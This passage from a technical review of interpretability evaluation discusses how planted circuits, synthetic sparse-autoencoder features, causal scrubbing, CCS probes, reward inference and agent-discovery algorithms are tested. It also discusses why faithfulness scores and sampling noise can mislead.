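The circuits do not always pass the harder test of ablating all the outside components together. With every outside component set to its average, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On the fraction program, where an output counted as wrong if it moved by 0.05 or more, accuracy fell to zero. Gupta and colleagues attribute such drops to combinations of activations that do not normally occur in the model. Another possibility is that the outside components matter jointly, which one-at-a-time training would not have prevented.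 Taking all the outside values from the same source input would help distinguish these explanations, because those values occur together in a real run.

The training method also doesn't guarantee a working model. Tan and colleagues wanted more planted circuits so that they could train a network to predict circuits in models it had not seen. They applied strict training to 30 programs from TracrBench, then reloaded each model and checked whether it reproduced its program's behaviour on new inputs. Twenty-one failed and one program did not compile in time, which left eight that passed. Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench models with near-perfect scores, so this result does not mean that most of those models are faulty. But anyone who plants a circuit has to check the model's behaviour before using it to judge a tool.

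Tan and colleagues also found one defective model among the 84 program-based InterpBench models they examined, and excluded another 48 because their circuits duplicated those of eight others. Many of the programs apply a single function, such as a cube or a cosine, to each item and need nearly the same connections. Success on all 86 models is therefore much weaker evidence than success on 86 different circuits would be.

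A high AUROC can also make a method look better than it is when circuits are small. In Tan and colleagues' test, the median circuit contained 5.7% of the model's connections. When ACDC was limited to reporting no more connections than the true circuit had, a median of 71% of those it reported were correct, and it found 56% of the true ones.

### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features instead of circuits. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction will stand for one concept. Mueller and colleagues found that in ordinary language models, these features were no better than individual neurons for locating the variables of a proposed algorithm. But the true features of those models are unknown, so it is hard to tell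 whether the autoencoders missed them.

InterpBench is of little use here, because a model that does one small task has too few features. Researchers instead generate artificial activations from directions they choose. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. The autoencoders were set to the correct dictionary size and number of active directions. Three types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variation in the activations, yet recovered almost none of the planted directions.

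A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of the features in one version of the data, so that version contained enough information to find them. The other types therefore failed there because of how they search or what they optimise.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, used more realistic artificial data, in which features are correlated, some are special cases of others, and they overlap because there are more features than dimensions. They found that one type of autoencoder, Matching Pursuit, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the noise from this overlap, without learning the planted features, so a developer who judged it by reconstruction would have mistaken this for progress.

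Researchers can also use planted features to test the benchmarks that rank autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 trained autoencoders with four controls. Three are deliberately broken, with random weights or a shuffled dictionary. The fourth is a "perfect oracle" that holds 4,096 of the true directions and returns their exact activations. If a measure of feature quality ranks a broken autoencoder above the oracle, the measure's logic is at fault, and training the autoencoders on more data would not correct it.

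### Planted reasoning for saliency maps

Researchers had earlier used the same approach on saliency methods, which map the pixels that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer. People usually judged these maps by whether they highlighted the expected object. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, 2022) argue that a classifier may recognise a baseball bat from the hitter and the glove. A correct map would then highlight the hitter and the glove but not the bat, so it would fail the usual test.

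Kim and colleagues made simple images containing any combination of a letter, a large box and a small box, at random positions. They labelled the images by a rule, such as "1 if both boxes are present", and trained a classifier on them. They tested the classifier on new images of every combination. Because some images differed in only one object, they could confirm which objects the classifier's answer depended on.

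They tested ten saliency methods under seven rules, and counted a map as correct if the overlap between the highlighted and true regions was more than half of their combined area. When the answer depended on one object, most methods did reasonably well on average, though all of them failed on some images. When it depended on several objects, none reached that threshold on average. Maps from classifiers with different rules also looked much alike, so a user could not have used them to tell which rule a classifier followed. Worst-case performance fell further when the images had more natural backgrounds.

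### Does failure here predict failure on large models?

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a "worst-case analysis". They argue that if a method cannot find accurate circuits in such small, single-purpose models, it will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. The saliency tests lend this some support, since methods did worse as the reasoning became more complex. But they assume that a model with a planted circuit is easier in every respect that matters to the method.

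The results from Mueller and colleagues allow a rough check, because they ran the same methods on a planted circuit and on ordinary language models. For the ordinary models, they measured how far a circuit's faithfulness was from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. All of these figures are for the Mary-and-John task:

| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, distance (lower is better) |
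|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact ablation of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG (activation version) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact ablation is a counterexample to the claim, because it did worse than chance on the planted circuit but had the best score on GPT-2. Plain EAP is another if we go by the 2024 comparison, in which it came last, since it did almost as well as exact ablation on GPT-2. Success on the planted circuit did not reliably predict success on other networks either. Information flow routes, which link components whose outputs and inputs look similar, scored 0.71 on the planted circuit but were little better than random on Qwen.

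This check involves only one planted model, and the two kinds of score measure different things. A circuit can be faithful without being the one the model uses, and Geng and colleagues found that the worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness even in InterpBench models. Exact ablation might therefore have found the wrong connections in GPT-2 too. But Gupta and colleagues' claim is about faithful results, and it does not hold on that measure.

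Whether a method's failure on a planted circuit carries over to other models depends on its cause. If the method fails because it ablates one component at a time and misses backups, it will probably have trouble with GPT-2, which has backup heads. If it fails because training to perfection has flattened the gradients, it may work well on a large model that is less certain of its answers. A tester can check this by comparing gradient estimates with real ablations for a few dozen connections in that model, without knowing the true circuit.

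## When the score itself prefers the wrong answer

Replacing gradient estimates with real ablations can expose an approximation failure, but it doesn't test the score itself. Most circuit discovery methods look for the circuit with the highest score, usually some form of faithfulness. If a wrong circuit scores higher than the right one, a more thorough search makes the method more likely to return a wrong circuit.

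A tester can check for this fault without running a search. The tester takes a test bed with a known answer and scores that answer and some wrong ones, using every input if possible. If a wrong answer scores higher, even an exhaustive search would not return the right one, so the tool has an oracle failure. If the right answer scores higher than the one the tool returned, the search was at fault. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a wrong answer the tester didn't try might still score higher.

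The network that computes 3x + 2 shows how a score can fail this test. Suppose it adds the outputs of two components, c1 = 3x and c2 = 2, and x is either 0 or 1. The planted circuit is c1, because only c1 responds to the input. The tester keeps one component, ablates the other and measures the average error:

| Kept | Ablated | Output for x = 0 (correct: 2) | Output for x = 1 (correct: 5) | Average error |
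|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | c2 set to zero | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| c2 | c1 set to zero | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| c1 | c2 resampled from the other input | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| c2 | c1 resampled from the other input | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Under zero ablation, the constant c2 beats the planted circuit, although the table covers every input. Under resampling, the planted circuit wins.

### Circuits of equal size

Geng and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 14 tasks. Four of the tasks used circuits that earlier researchers had worked out in small language models, including the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2. The other ten came from InterpBench, whose circuits are planted. In each circuit, they replaced some of the parts with the same number from elsewhere in the network, so every version was the same size. They replaced anywhere from a single part to 75% of the circuit, with up to 30 random versions at each level.

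They then measured two things for each circuit S. The score under test, F(S), measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's on 100 validation prompts, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Q(S), the measure used to judge F(S), is the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit and the full model give the same answer. In one task, the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, and Q(S) counts any later year as correct.

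The score misranks a pair of circuits, B (better) and W (worse), if:

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

With resampling, the score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the four language-model tasks, and between 0.7% and 16.3% on the planted ones. Zero ablation usually made this worse. On the task about years, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuit with the higher score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on the yardstick. Mean ablation was sometimes worse still. Geng and colleagues compared the published Mary-and-John circuit with its edited versions and found that the score misranked 33.9% of pairs under mean ablation and 3.9% under zero ablation.

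The comparison was repeated on circuits that four discovery methods had found in the language models. Under resampling, the score misranked 13.2% of pairs from edge-level subnetwork probing, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. Two other scores, based on the margin between right and wrong answers, had similar problems.

### How much of this is noise?

These comparisons of edited circuits involve no search, but some misrankings could be due to which prompts were sampled, because Geng and colleagues counted any difference larger than rounding error as a misranking.

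Many of the gaps are tiny. Each circuit ran three times on every test prompt, each time with replacement activations from a different prompt. On a task with one answer per prompt, a gap of one percentage point is therefore three answers out of 300, which could all come from a single prompt. The median gap among misranked pairs is one point for the edited language-model circuits under resampling and about half a point for the planted circuits. Testing on another 100 prompts could easily reverse gaps this small.

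Counting only gaps of at least five points gives a different picture. These figures pool all the pairs of edited circuits in each group:

| Pairs misranked | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model circuits, any gap | 5.7% | 15.5% | 32.1% |
| Language-model circuits, 5 points or more | 0.7% | 5.9% | 21.0% |
| Planted circuits, any gap | 3.1% | 6.0% | 33.2% |
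| Planted circuits, 5 points or more | 0.7% | 2.2% | 23.2% |

Most of the effect disappears under resampling. Even a five-point gap can be noise if two circuits disagree on many prompts. Noise is a particular concern for the discovery methods' rates of 13.2% to 24.4%, because only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs behind them had a gap of at least five points. The zero-ablation results are much more secure, because a sample of 100 prompts is very unlikely to produce average gaps of 25 points in more than half of all pairs by chance.

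The yardstick raises a different problem because it also ablates everything outside the circuit, always by resampling. A score that uses zero ablation can conflict with it no matter how much data there is, as the 3x + 2 example shows. Whether the score is then wrong depends on which kind of ablation defines the right circuit.

Resampling is the right ablation for the planted circuits because their training used it. All ten match the full model on at least 97% of test answers. Yet in 364 of 1,769 comparisons, zero ablation gave a higher score to an edited circuit that was at least five points worse. Resampling misranked only 50 pairs, none by as much as five points. A tool that looks for these circuits with zero ablation therefore almost certainly has an oracle failure. For circuits in ordinary language models, nothing comparable determines which ablation is right.

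Even when the score and the yardstick both use resampling, they can still disagree with unlimited data, because the score compares probabilities while the yardstick compares answers. Suppose two prompts each have two possible answers, and the full model gives the first answer a probability of 51% on one prompt and 99% on the other. Circuit W gives it 49% and 99%, while circuit B gives it 51% and 70%. B favors the same answer as the model on both prompts and W on only one, but W's average KL divergence is much lower, at 0.0004 compared with about 0.15 for B. The score therefore ranks W above B, which counts as an error because the yardstick defines the correct ranking, although W is arguably the better copy of the model.

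Testing more prompts would show which misrankings are noise. Some InterpBench models are small enough to run on every input if the inputs are short, which would remove the sampling. Neither test would show that the circuit with the higher Q is the real mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they measure behaviour and that a circuit can match a model's answers through a different mechanism.

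### Restoring the model's own signals

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablating the rest of the network changes the circuit's inputs, so a circuit may score well because it handles those altered inputs.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovery results. Each pair was either two circuits found by the same method, or one such circuit and the original. They restored the full model's activations on some connections outside the circuits, without changing the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that, when restored, corrected the ranking on both the validation and the test prompts. For 60 pairs, a set containing roughly 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

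Noise in the score probably doesn't explain these cases, because the score had misranked every selected pair on both sets of prompts. But the figure of 96 is hard to interpret, because the experimenters tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair and had no matched random controls. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of correcting the ranking on both sets of prompts, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. The real attempts were not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

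A useful control would be to make the same 50 attempts on pairs that the score ranks correctly. If restoring activations often made those rankings wrong, the experiment would show that rankings are easy to change, but not that altered inputs cause the errors. If it rarely did, the case for context distortion would be much stronger.

### How a wrong hypothesis passes causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing to test hypotheses about what a network computes. The tester replaces the network's activations with the values they take on other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, these swaps should not change the network's average error.

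*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small programs whose workings are known. In one test, a program adds four digits in a particular order, and the hypotheses propose different orders. The method worked well here, and hypotheses that were more mistaken produced larger errors. But it can accept a plainly false hypothesis.

In the simplest example, the task is XOR, but the model returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second. According to this hypothesis, the first bit doesn't matter, so the tester replaces each input with a random one that has the same second bit. The model's output is then 0 or 1 with equal probability.

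| Input | Correct answer | Model's output | Error before the swap | Expected error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average error stays the same because the swaps reduce the error on two inputs and increase it on the other two. This is an oracle failure, since the calculation covers every input and every possible swap.

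The model in this example does no better than guessing, but the same thing can happen with a better model. Another program adds up a list of numbers ending in 1 or −1, then mistakenly adds 2. The false hypothesis is that it ignores the last number. Before the swaps, the error is always 2. Afterwards it is 0 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 2 half the time, so the average is still 2. Random answers would have an average error of 6.

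*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends checking the error on each input instead of only the average. In the XOR example, every error changes by 0.5, which shows that the hypothesis is false. Comparing the scrubbed outputs with the model's original outputs, instead of with the correct answers, would also work, because the disagreement would rise from 0 to 0.5 and nothing would cancel it out.

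Neither repair helps if two hypotheses describe different procedures that always give the same result. A hypothesis that part of a network sorts a list can pass no matter which sorting method the network uses. One reply to the post argues that causal scrubbing is best understood as a test of one prediction, and a false hypothesis can still make a true prediction.

### Probes for what a model knows

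A language model's output may contradict information stored in its weights, for example when it repeats a common misconception. Researchers would like to identify that information directly from the model's activations. Labelled examples are hard to get, because people can label statements by what they believe to be true, but not by what the model has stored.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced, tries to avoid the need for labels. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe converts the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Training minimises the sum of this loss over all questions:

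loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes a probability of 0.5 for both. The idea is that few features of a model's activations other than knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy both terms of the probe's loss. For example, a probe could output p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the question contains the letter z, and p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1 when it doesn't. Both terms would be zero for every question, so this probe would have the lowest possible loss no matter how many questions were added.

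The theorem assumes that the probe can compute the feature. Real CCS probes take a weighted sum of the activations and squash it into a number between 0 and 1, so they can get close to zero loss only for features that such a sum can pick out. Farquhar and colleagues therefore point out that the theorem doesn't show which probe will result from training.

Their experiments address that gap, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With ordinary prompts, CCS and two simpler methods that also use no labels could tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The experimenters then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. The simpler methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did CCS from many of its random starting points.

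A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. The probes may not have been tracking Alice's beliefs, because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, a probe could get the same result by checking whether Alice's word matched the label at the end of the prompt.

Probes trained with labels still worked well, so the activations contained enough information. The failure comes from the training objective, which does not favour the review over a more prominent feature. One of the simpler methods does not use the consistency conditions at all, yet its predictions matched those of CCS more often than would be expected from their accuracies alone, so the conditions seem to contribute little.

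Burns has argued that only a few features will behave like knowledge, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. If they are right, stricter consistency conditions would rule out the "Banana" feature but not the one for Alice's opinion.

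### Mappings with no limits

The theorem by Sutter and colleagues, that any network matches any algorithm if the transformation between them can be arbitrarily complex, also holds with unlimited data. It requires five conditions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with text, even if the list never ends.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
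- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

It also covers only swaps that use values arising from real inputs, as is usual in practice.

The transformation can then work roughly like a lookup table, mapping each swap to activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

The last condition excludes networks with random weights, so the theorem does not cover the perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) that Sutter and colleagues found in random language models. That result is separate experimental evidence. Practical transformations also have limits. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, a flexible transformation matched two algorithms almost perfectly in every layer, but IIA for a third stayed at about 50%, probably because the transformation was not powerful enough.

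An exact run can't expose this problem if the transformation is fitted to every input, because that leaves no inputs on which a lookup table could fail. Holding some inputs back can expose it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a transformation on Mary-and-John sentences with one set of names and tested it on other names, IIA was low. Holding back sentences at random would not have been enough, because transformations generalised to new sentences that could share names with the training sentences, even in random models.

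A tester can also restrict the transformation, for example to linear ones, before the exact run. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, IIA under a linear transformation rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas a complex transformation scored almost perfectly from the start. But Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that the linear score was higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear transformation can learn part of the task itself.

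### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer what an agent wants from what it does. It represents those wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action or its result. The agent's policy specifies what it does in every situation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, so their analysis is an exact run.

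The observer must also allow for mistakes, since people don't always act in their own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a planner, which turns the agent's reward function into a policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can produce that policy whatever the reward.

Suppose an agent lives in two rooms and at each step can either stay or move. It always moves from the left room to the right one, then stays there. At least three explanations fit:

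| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for leaving the left room or staying in the right one, 0 otherwise | Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for leaving the left room or staying in the right one, 0 otherwise | Chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | Follows this policy whatever the reward |

An assistant that had to lock the agent in one room would choose the room on the right under the first explanation and the room on the left under the second. Under the third, the choice would make no difference.

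Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols in any reasonable programming language, so the first two explanations are about equally simple. The third needs little more than a description of the policy itself, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue is simpler than a realistic account of human wants and biases. Watching the agent in other situations may not help either, because an agent that always does the opposite of what serves a reversed reward behaves the same in every situation as one that sensibly pursues the original reward.

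The observer must assume something about the planner that observation cannot supply, such as that people are usually not trying to make themselves worse off. The proof is not specific to people, so it also applies to an auditor who infers an AI system's goals only from its behaviour. Other evidence, such as the system's activations, might help.

Suppose the observer does assume that the agent plans perfectly. The reversed reward no longer fits, but others still do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study how much ambiguity remains with infinite data and whether it matters. These three reward functions all lead to the same policy in the two rooms, if the agent values each step at 0.9 times the one before:

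| Step | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left to right | 1 | 5.5 | −4 |
| Right to right | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right to left | 0 | −5 | −5 |

Reward A gives 1 for every step that ends in the right room. Reward C does the same but subtracts 5 for each move. Reward B comes from A by potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds 0.9 × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. Here Φ is 0 for the left room and 5 for the right. When the rewards are added up over time, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting room, so A and B rank all plans from a given room in the same order.

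Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result for the intended use. Let f(R) be what unlimited data of a given kind reveal about a reward function R, and g(R) be what the user wants to compute from it. The data are sufficient if, for any two reward functions:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

If the user wants to choose the best actions, confusing A with B is harmless, because potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. Confusing A with C is harmless only in some environments. Suppose a trapdoor always returns the agent to the left room one step after it enters the right one. The agent should still move right whenever it can under A, but it should stay on the left under C, because each visit to the right room loses more reward than it gains.

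Watching a perfect planner in the rooms with the trapdoor would distinguish A from C. But if the planner might be reversed, watching it would not distinguish A from negative A, or C from negative C, and anyone choosing actions for the agent would need to know which sign was right.

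## Adding sampling and noise one step at a time

A method can pass the exact run and still fail on real data. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that shows how. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

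### An algorithm that needs exact distributions

In the simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches its chosen side with probability 0.75 and slides to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that learns of the change will choose left, and this response marks it as an agent.

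The algorithm first builds a causal graph of six variables. Three describe a single game: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. The other three are the mechanisms behind these, namely the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. To test for an edge from W to V, the experimenters fix all the other variables Y, set W to two different values and compare the results. The algorithm draws the edge if, for some choice of values:

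P(V | do(W = w, Y = y)) ≠ P(V | do(W = w′, Y = y))

Here "do" means the experimenters set the values themselves. The algorithm then looks for a decision rule that responds to what matters for the system's goal, such as where the cheese is, and stops responding once the system's choice has no consequences.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this algorithm recovers the correct graph from exact distributions under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change. When an assumption is false, the algorithm can fail even with exact distributions, which is an oracle failure. For instance, if a human and a robot share one goal, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

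Even when the assumptions hold, testing for "≠" on samples can produce false edges. The mouse's choice affects its chance of cheese only through its position. If the experimenters place the mouse on the right, it gets the cheese 90% of the time whatever it chose, so there should be no edge from choice to cheese. If they play 100 games with each choice, the two cheese counts will be equal in only about 9% of such experiments, and the algorithm will draw a false edge in the other 91%. With 1,000 games per choice, the counts match only 3% of the time, so more data makes the error more likely. Kenton and colleagues note that complete precision would take infinitely many games.

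False edges would often make the algorithm stop with an error, because it checks that each ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism. Without that check, noise could also hide an agent. If the mouse sometimes explores at random, its choices will differ slightly between samples even when they have no consequences. The algorithm would treat this difference as a continued response and not classify the choice as a decision.

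### Threshold and sample size

The obvious repair is to draw an edge only if the two frequencies differ by more than some threshold. To see what this costs, consider a variant with a real edge from choice to cheese. A mouse that chose left but slipped to the right arrives off balance, and gets the cheese 80% of the time instead of 90%. The table gives the approximate chance of a false edge in the original example and of a missed edge in the variant, for a single comparison:

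| Threshold | 100 games per choice | 400 games per choice | 1,600 games per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 56% false, 6% missed | 32% false, 0.1% missed | 6% false, almost none missed |
| 5 points | 19% false, 18% missed | 2% false, 3% missed | almost none of either |
| 12 points | 0.3% false, 69% missed | almost none false, 80% missed | almost none false, 95% missed |

Any threshold between zero and the true gap of 10 points works given enough data. A threshold above the gap does worse as data accumulate, because the estimate settles at 10 points, below the threshold.

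*On sample complexity of conditional independence testing with Von Mises estimator* (2023) proves a guarantee for the PC algorithm when the independence test's threshold is half the weakest true dependence. The sample size that guarantees a correct result grows with the inverse square of that dependence, so halving the dependence quadruples the sample size. Someone who built the test bed knows the weakest dependence, but anyone studying an ordinary system has to guess it.

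Researchers more often fix the rate of false edges, usually at 5%, and it stays there however large the sample. The mouse's graph has 30 possible edges, of which seven are real. If each of the 23 absent edges had one independent test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false edge would be 69% with any amount of data. *PAIR-CI* (2026), which proposes a new test for causal discovery, corrects its own earlier version on this point. For the graph to become reliably correct, the level has to shrink as the sample grows. Colombo and Maathuis therefore treat the level as a tuning parameter, and smaller values tend to give graphs with fewer edges. False or missing edges can also lead to wrong arrows, as *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) points out, because the algorithm works out directions from the edges it has kept and removed.

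Another option is to avoid yes-or-no decisions about single edges. *Sample Efficient Bayesian Learning of Causal Graphs from Interventions* (2024) notes that most work on causal discovery from interventions assumes unlimited interventional samples. Its method tracks the probability of each possible arrangement of arrows around a set of variables and updates these probabilities as samples arrive.

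The same arithmetic applies to circuits. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so testing each at the 5% level would flag about 1,600 even if none had any effect. Testers also tend to choose what to examine next after seeing earlier results. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) argues that estimates designed for a single fixed sample can then mislead, and proposes error bounds that remain valid whenever the tester stops.

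### How much circuits change when the data change

Most circuit discovery methods end by scoring connections and keeping the highest-scoring ones, so a small change in the scores can change the circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, three of the researchers who enumerated the XOR circuits, measured this effect in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (ICML 2026).

They first define the quantity that a method is trying to estimate. For a prompt x and an altered version x′, let S(e, x, x′) be the change in the model's output when connection e carries its value from x′ instead of x. The population score is the average over every pair of prompts that the task could produce:

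μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)]

An exact run would use μₑ. A real study averages S over the prompts it happens to have.

Each exact value of S takes two runs of the model, so scoring every connection in GPT-2 small on 50 prompts takes about 3.2 million runs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard calculated exact scores on two tasks, the Mary-and-John sentences and naming a later year. The standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was often about half the mean. With plain EAP, the gradient estimate, it often exceeded the mean.

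Averaging over 100 prompts reduces a spread of half the mean to 5% of the mean, so these figures are less serious than they sound. But connections near the cutoff are still hard to rank. Suppose the last place in a circuit should go to a connection with a population score of 1.00, and the runner-up has 0.95. If both have a spread of 0.5 and vary independently, it takes about 800 prompts to separate them by two standard errors. With a spread of 1, it takes 3,200. EAP's average scores also tended to be lower than the exact ones, and using more prompts doesn't remove that shift.

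To compare circuits, the study uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits have ten connections each and share eight, they contain 12 different connections in total, so J is 8/12, or 0.67. J is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common.

The main experiment ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters each, and changed the data in three ways. The first, bootstrap resampling, drew prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts repeat and others are missing. The second generated fresh datasets, and the third paraphrased the prompts. The average Jaccard index was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for fresh datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The paraphrase average excludes subject–verb agreement because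 the experimenters considered that task's prompts too simple to paraphrase. On the five combinations of model and task that had all three changes, the averages were 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard conclude that sampling noise changes circuits more than rewording does. But a bootstrap dataset has about the same sampling error as a fresh one of the same size, so some other difference between the runs probably explains the gap between 0.43 and 0.75. In the basic Llama model, the bootstrap circuits for the Mary-and-John task disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from fresh datasets. The figure of 0.561 therefore doesn't measure sampling noise alone.

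Changing the settings could have a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two variants of EAP-IG gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections for the task about years. The circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), but they disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. For the Mary-and-John task, another pair of settings gave circuits that shared one connection (a Jaccard index of 0.071), though this is less striking because each circuit matched the model on less than a third of prompts.

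Some of this disagreement comes from differences in what the variants measure, not from noise, so unlimited data would not remove it. In the task about years, the two variants used different ablations, and one summed each connection's scores over the prompts while the other took the median. A connection that matters greatly on one prompt in ten and not at all on the others has a large sum but a median of zero. EAP and EAP-IG, by contrast, approximate the same quantity in different ways.

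However, the circuits were far from arbitrary. The experimenters found 330 circuits in GPT-2 for the task about years under varied settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any of these circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80% of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* also found circuits to be more stable than random ones of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42, though it tested only one model on one task. *CIRCUS* (2026) uses such frequencies to sort connections into core, contingent and noise, though the sorting depends on which settings the tester varied.

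### Why instability does not prove that the answer is undetermined

Non-identifiability would make circuits unstable, but Méloux, Portet and Peyrard point out that a small sample or a poor approximation would too. A tester could in principle reduce the instability from these last two causes.

The cutoff example shows that a bootstrap at a single sample size would hardly distinguish a shortage of data from a true tie. Suppose nine places in a ten-connection circuit are clear and two candidates compete for the tenth. In one network their population scores are 1.00 and 0.95, and in another both are exactly 1.00, each with a spread of 0.5. With 100 prompts, repeated runs have an average Jaccard index of 0.93 in the first network and 0.91 in the second. With 3,200 prompts, the index rises to 1.00 in the first network and stays at 0.91 in the second.

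In GPT-2, the bootstrap overlaps sometimes clustered around several values. Ties between different circuits would produce this pattern, but so would a few borderline connections.

Stability is just as inconclusive, because a tool can give the same incomplete answer every time. In the 11-bit network, the tool that ablates one component at a time misses a and b on every run over the full set of inputs.

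### Different causes of variance

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces part of the instability to the way EAP-IG scores connections. EAP-IG changes the input gradually from the altered prompt to the original. It multiplies the total change in a connection's activation by the average slope of the output with respect to that activation. This score is inaccurate if the activation changes most where the slope is small.

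Their proof uses an output that is the sum of two branches, y₁ and y₂. Over three equal steps of the input, the values are:

| Step | Change in y₁ | Slope for y₁ | Change in y₂ | Slope for y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

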